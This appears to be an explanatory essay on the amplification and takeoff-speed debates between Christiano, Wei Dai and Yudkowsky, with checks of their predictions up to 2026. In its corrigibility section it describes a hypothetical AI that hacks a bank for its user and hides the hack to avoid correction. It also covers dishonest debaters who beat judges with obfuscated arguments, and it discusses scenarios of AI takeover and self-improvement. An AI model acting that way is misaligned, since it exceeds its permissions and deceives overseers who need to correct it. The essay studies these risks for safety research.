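In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he and Christiano tried this on a subtly ambiguous 20-word sentence about restless schoolchildren. Christiano would split the sentence in two at each of the 19 possible places. One split, for example, comes after "Some of the undisciplined children in his class". For each split, the team asks what each half is likely to mean, then what each pair of meanings would mean when combined and how plausible the result is. The team works out the meanings of each half by the same method. The number of questions soon explodes, and the people asking them need to know a lot of linguistics.

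Wei Dai then pointed out that an AI using Christiano's method may have to learn a harder skill before it can acquire an easier one. In 2018, machine learning could produce a decent translator but not a linguist. An AI that had to become a linguist first would lose to a rival trained directly on pairs of translated sentences, even if it was above the threshold. Christiano agreed that this is a general limitation of his method. Language models have since learned to do both, so the example is dated, but the same problem could arise with any skill that is easier to learn than to explain.

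The main argument of Wei Dai's post is that understanding a request is like translating it. Ordinary language is full of ambiguities that people with a shallow grasp of it don't notice. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realising it.

He thinks the same is true of corrigibility, which means roughly being helpful to users while keeping them in control. To be helpful, people rely on a sense of what humans are like and on judgement about what the person they're helping would want, and they mostly can't explain how they do it. An AI without that knowledge might hack into a bank if its user asked it to make money.

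Christiano replied that this would be a mistake rather than a betrayal, and that a competent AI could probably avoid it. It would be a betrayal if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He doesn't expect a small core of reasoning to be good at understanding people from the start. He hopes it will never work against the user, and that it will get better at modelling users and noticing ambiguity as people amplify it. Wei Dai conceded that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

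Christiano's distinction answers the bank example fairly well. But good intentions can also get lost when a task is split up, as in one of his own examples. One copy asks "What does the user want?" and another asks which behaviour is best according to the answer. Both questions seem harmless, but the second treats a guess about the user as the truth, so the AI has no reason to check. Christiano would rather ask what to do given that the answer is only a best guess. People have to know to ask it that way, and he admits he doesn't know exactly what they should do to stay corrigible throughout.

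Wei Dai says the same dilemma returns if the team tries to learn what it lacks from people outside. If the AI communicates with outsiders in large pieces, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, and if it uses small pieces, it again misses most of what they know. Christiano had already granted that outside information involves a trade-off between benefit and risk, but he claims that this problem is now potentially separate from the problem of training the AI. That separation would be useful, but the problem would still need to be solved.

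Wei Dai also asks why anyone would use amplification if the people in it only carry out literal-minded steps, like "human transistors", when one could write the algorithm down or have a machine learn directly. Christiano's main answer is that people may be able to write a procedure that works but takes exponentially long, and amplification with training after each round might turn it into something fast enough to compete.

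Another commenter asked whether many rounds of amplification add anything beyond more computing power and information, and Christiano said they don't. So extra rounds can't make up for a core of reasoning that is below the threshold, and amplification will get stuck unless a small core is already good enough to build on.

Wei Dai still had doubts in 2025, when he wrote in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

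### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Later experiments, in which people debated difficult questions in front of a judge, exposed a problem that neither of them had stressed in 2018. Christiano and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a long chain of plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the error. If one step in 100 is wrong, a random guess has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because many true claims need them.

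This is worse for Christiano's hopes than the loss of a translator's ear for language. A competent person can examine any of the small, clear pieces here, but the group still can't tell whether the whole is sound.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around it. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the debate continues from there. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

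That theorem is real progress on checking answers, but it applies to an idealised game, and a long chain of steps may not be stable if every step is essential. It also doesn't address Wei Dai's worry about knowledge that people can use but can't put into words.

### Reachable, but how soon?

Even if Christiano is right that some small core of reasoning can be amplified to any level, AI progress wouldn't necessarily jump when somebody finds that core, because the definition of reachability allows a chain of improvements of any length.

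The definition makes progress gradual in one sense, because each agent in the chain can be no better than the amplified version of the one before. A single round could still add a lot, and a fast computer could get through many rounds in a day. But that depends on how much work each round takes and how much it improves the agent. Christiano guessed that the work for general relativity would come to three million years of human thought, though a good student learns the theory in a few years.

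## What did the 2021 MIRI debates show, and how have their predictions fared?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky read *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat, typing his objections as he went, and Christiano then joined him to argue. They never agreed on a test that would settle the matter. But over several days they worked out fairly precisely where they disagree about universality, and both made predictions that we can now check.

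Yudkowsky accepted much of the passage on universality thresholds, including that universality may well first appear in systems weaker than humans. But he said Christiano needed to show much more. Slow takeoff requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, and that AI has to arrive about four years before any AI that becomes dangerous when its builders simply add computing power. Yudkowsky saw nothing in the essay that guaranteed such a gap. He didn't see why a weak universal system, once it had 100 times more computation, should take another five years to get anywhere really interesting.

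How much more a lab can spend depends a lot on how much it was already spending. A lab that built the first version for $1 million can probably find $100 million, but one that spent $10 billion can't find $1 trillion. Christiano expected the second situation because he thought companies would be investing close to the maximum by then.

### The core of generality

Yudkowsky believes in a core of generality, which is compact cognitive machinery that works across many domains once somebody finds it. His evidence is the same leap from chimps to humans that Christiano's selection argument tries to explain. Even if evolution wasn't selecting for technology, it still produced brains that could eventually design nuclear plants, by changing a modest number of genes in an animal that needed to chip handaxes and outwit its rivals. So some small changes to a mind open up a huge range of new abilities,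 and AI developers could come across such a change too.

This seems right, but it leaves open how capable the first AI with such a core would be, and whether AI has one already. Christiano said he didn't feel that GPT-3 was missing any core, and expected systems like it to "gracefully glide up" to human level. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns. He guessed that the decisive system might be an odd prototype at the edge of the field, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, though he could imagine it coming from the crowded mainstream.

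So far, the evidence favors Christiano on this point. The strongest systems of 2026 descend from GPT-3 and come from the most crowded part of the field.

Yudkowsky also complained that the essay assumes smooth progress by default, finds a reason to set aside each exception, and returns to the default. He said someone could write a similar essay that took abrupt progress as the default. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has 10% of its market value.

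AI Impacts' survey of past technologies gives some idea of how strongly to expect smooth progress by default. Across 38 trends, it found ten events that caused large, well-documented jumps. But its researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to correct for this and got a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, partly because a jump right around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at any point. Smooth progress seems a reasonable starting assumption, but Yudkowsky is right that it can't settle the argument by itself.

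### From never to some day

In the debate, Ajeya Cotra suggested asking how long a given AI would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. For an AI below the threshold, the answer is never. Cotra thought Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from never to a fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very long time and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

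He argued that whatever the decisive system does, an earlier one could do practically the same thing more slowly. If one AI can reach superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier AI would have got there first. He guessed that the time needed halves every year.

The participants discussed a range from two years down to two hours, which spans about 13 halvings. At Christiano's rate of one halving a year, the two-hour AI would arrive 13 years after the two-year AI, and 11 years after the two-year AI had finished its work. For the two-hour AI to finish first, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks. Yudkowsky thought something like that could happen, and Christiano didn't.

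Christiano made a similar point about when AI overtakes human researchers. Suppose human researchers double the quality of AI every year. An AI that does the same work alone, and gets faster as it improves, should overtake them when it also needs about a year per doubling. Christiano asked why it would instead overtake them when it needs only ten seconds, which would require skipping all the speeds in between.

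He expected each doubling to take a year until AI took over the research, after which the next would take six months, the one after that three, and so on. These later doublings would add up to one year. In reality something would slow the process down, but progress could still explode within a year of AI taking over the research, even without a jump at that point.

Christiano wasn't very confident in his own view. He put about a 30% probability on a fast takeoff and 10–20% on Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario.

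### What a reactor does near the threshold

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave this way. He pointed to the nuclear chain reaction, which dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001. At 0.999, one initial neutron leads to a total of about 1,000, including itself. At 1.001, the number of neutrons per generation doubles only about every 693 generations.

The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, reached a multiplication factor of about 1.0006, and its power took about two minutes to double. That was slow enough for a person to control, because a small fraction of the neutrons come out seconds late and stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second. Without the late neutrons, doubling would have taken a second or two.

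Fermi's team also had plenty of warning. One neutron leads to a total of ten at a multiplication factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so the readings climb steeply as the factor approaches one. The team used these readings to work out in advance which layer of the pile would start the chain reaction. Yudkowsky says that a nearly critical pile existed an hour before the critical one and produced no useful power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects early profits, but the threshold could still be predicted.

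If a generation is the time that one AI model takes to help build the next, and this is six months, then doubling takes almost 350 years at a factor of 1.001. At 1.5, it takes about ten months, or twelve days if a generation also shrinks to a week. A lab could therefore cross the threshold without noticing much and still be in serious trouble soon afterwards, if better AI quickly raises the factor and shortens the generations. Yudkowsky expects that to happen, but the reactor example doesn't show how fast it would.

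### Who gets to claim vindication?

Yudkowsky often said that events such as AlphaGo's success had surprised people with Christiano's views. Christiano answered that anyone who wants credit for being right has to predict something in advance. He estimated that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the first AlphaGo was only modestly ahead of this trend. He conceded that a 2017 successor was probably about ten years ahead, and attributed this to a large company entering a field where individual programmers had done most of the work.

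People's memories of what surprised them were also unreliable. Yudkowsky recalled expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol, but a reader found two forecasting sites that had it at about 65% just before the match. (In 2014, though, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had thought a computer champion might be about a decade away.)

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky said his firmest views were about what happens very late, and that he'd be only mildly surprised if AI was a big deal by 2031 without anything like human-level general intelligence. That makes his view hard to test before the end. Christiano thought it was fine to have such a view, but not to claim it had a good track record.

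### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear difference, on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his odds as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal, so Yudkowsky won the bet. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was by far the hardest.

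Yudkowsky earns one bit of credit for this under the scoring rule in Christiano's post, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano thought this was too big an update, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit.

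He had also said that a gold might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradually building bigger models. But he said it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

In 2025, Christiano wrote on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that the choice of problems might happen to favor a traditional theorem prover, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

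Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the IMO gold was incremental progress. Five of that year's problems were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, for only the second time since 2000. Google's model had already solved a harder problem in May, and a specialised Google system had solved a much harder one in 2024. That system scored 28 points with more time than the contestants had, so the rise to 35 a year later looks small.

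*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* emphasizes the methods more. The new systems were general language models working without outside tools, and prediction markets had given gold a low probability. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a colleague had pursued a research idea that few believed in, which sounds like the kind of neglected insight Yudkowsky expects to matter. Yet Google solved the same five problems that summer with a somewhat different approach, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field. The bet is evidence about which man better forecasts AI progress in mathematics, but it provides little evidence about whose view of takeoff is right.

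### Coding assistants and investment

Christiano made a more direct prediction about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model. He expected such coding assistants to quickly reach a starting revenue below $10 million a year, then double it every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its general release.

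Revenue grew far faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had considered betting on "literally anything else but that", and he would have won. But he had also said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would much surprise him, so the outcome doesn't confirm any forecast of his. Christiano had expected both usefulness and profit to rise smoothly, except for jumps that depend on when companies release products. One product's revenue can also jump because customers switch from its rivals. The revenue growth therefore shows that progress was fast, but it is at most weak evidence that progress was discontinuous.

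Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. Yudkowsky asked how one company could keep such a lead if competition works as Christiano thinks. Christiano guessed that the lead wouldn't last and that Nvidia's shares would fall behind those of other AI companies. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company to be worth $5 trillion. This counts against Christiano, because his case for smooth progress relies on competitors catching up.

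Christiano did much better on investment, probably his clearest success among the 2021 predictions. He expected spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars and then trillions, largely in hope of future profits, while AI was still short of taking over. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his own model. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mainly for AI.

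### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Christiano predicted that AI would gradually automate AI research before any takeover, and that coding would get much faster first. Yudkowsky thought that AI doing all the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs but still has trouble with new ideas.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

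This is an example of mediocre self-improvement, which Christiano said would come before the excellent kind. Yudkowsky never denied that, but he said the mediocre kind might come only a month or an hour earlier. Repeating the test on a method that no model has seen would be more informative, especially if the score rose from 15% to 100% within a few months.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. According to its data from September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 and above the earlier trend. Those five points equal about four months of progress at the old rate, whereas Christiano put the jump in Go at ten years of progress. The index shows fast and perhaps accelerating progress, but no discontinuity in present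 ability.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found a sharper change in OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen code from the company. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

In 2021, Christiano asked whether graphs of this sort would look distinctive when AI reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky didn't commit to an answer, so the result isn't a successful prediction of his. It still fits poorly with Christiano's views, since he expected progress to be perhaps twice as fast once AI did most of the research, and thought crowded fields rarely break their trends so sharply. However, the change was in the rate of improvement, and the error itself didn't suddenly drop. The data also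 come from one company, and a lower error on its code doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to the same degree. Of the three measurements, this one comes closest to separating the two views, and it leans towards Yudkowsky's.

### World output, and what Christiano says now

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted this, because he expected regulation to keep weaker AI from building houses or selling medicines. Christiano replied that the early growth would come from things like factories, chips and solar panels. The International Monetary Fund put world growth in 2025 at a little over 3%. That is consistent with both views so far, but Christiano's prediction requires growth to pick up before AI becomes able to take over.

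Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, reports that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

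If that happens, takeoff will probably be fast by Christiano's definition, because the economy is growing at 3% and has barely started the four-year doubling that a slow takeoff requires. The economy could take several years to respond to superintelligence, so the four-year doubling might still come first. But Christiano now gives superintelligence within the next year about the same odds he gave in 2021 to a fast takeoff ever happening.

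AI's abilities could rise steeply but smoothly to a dangerous level while the economy hardly changes. That would fit Christiano's view of the technology and Yudkowsky's view of its impact.

Christiano wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until their security and their methods for controlling AI are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In 2021, he told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing to do it. A pause could lead to a hard takeoff in the same way if computing power keeps growing in the meantime and the labs all restart at once.
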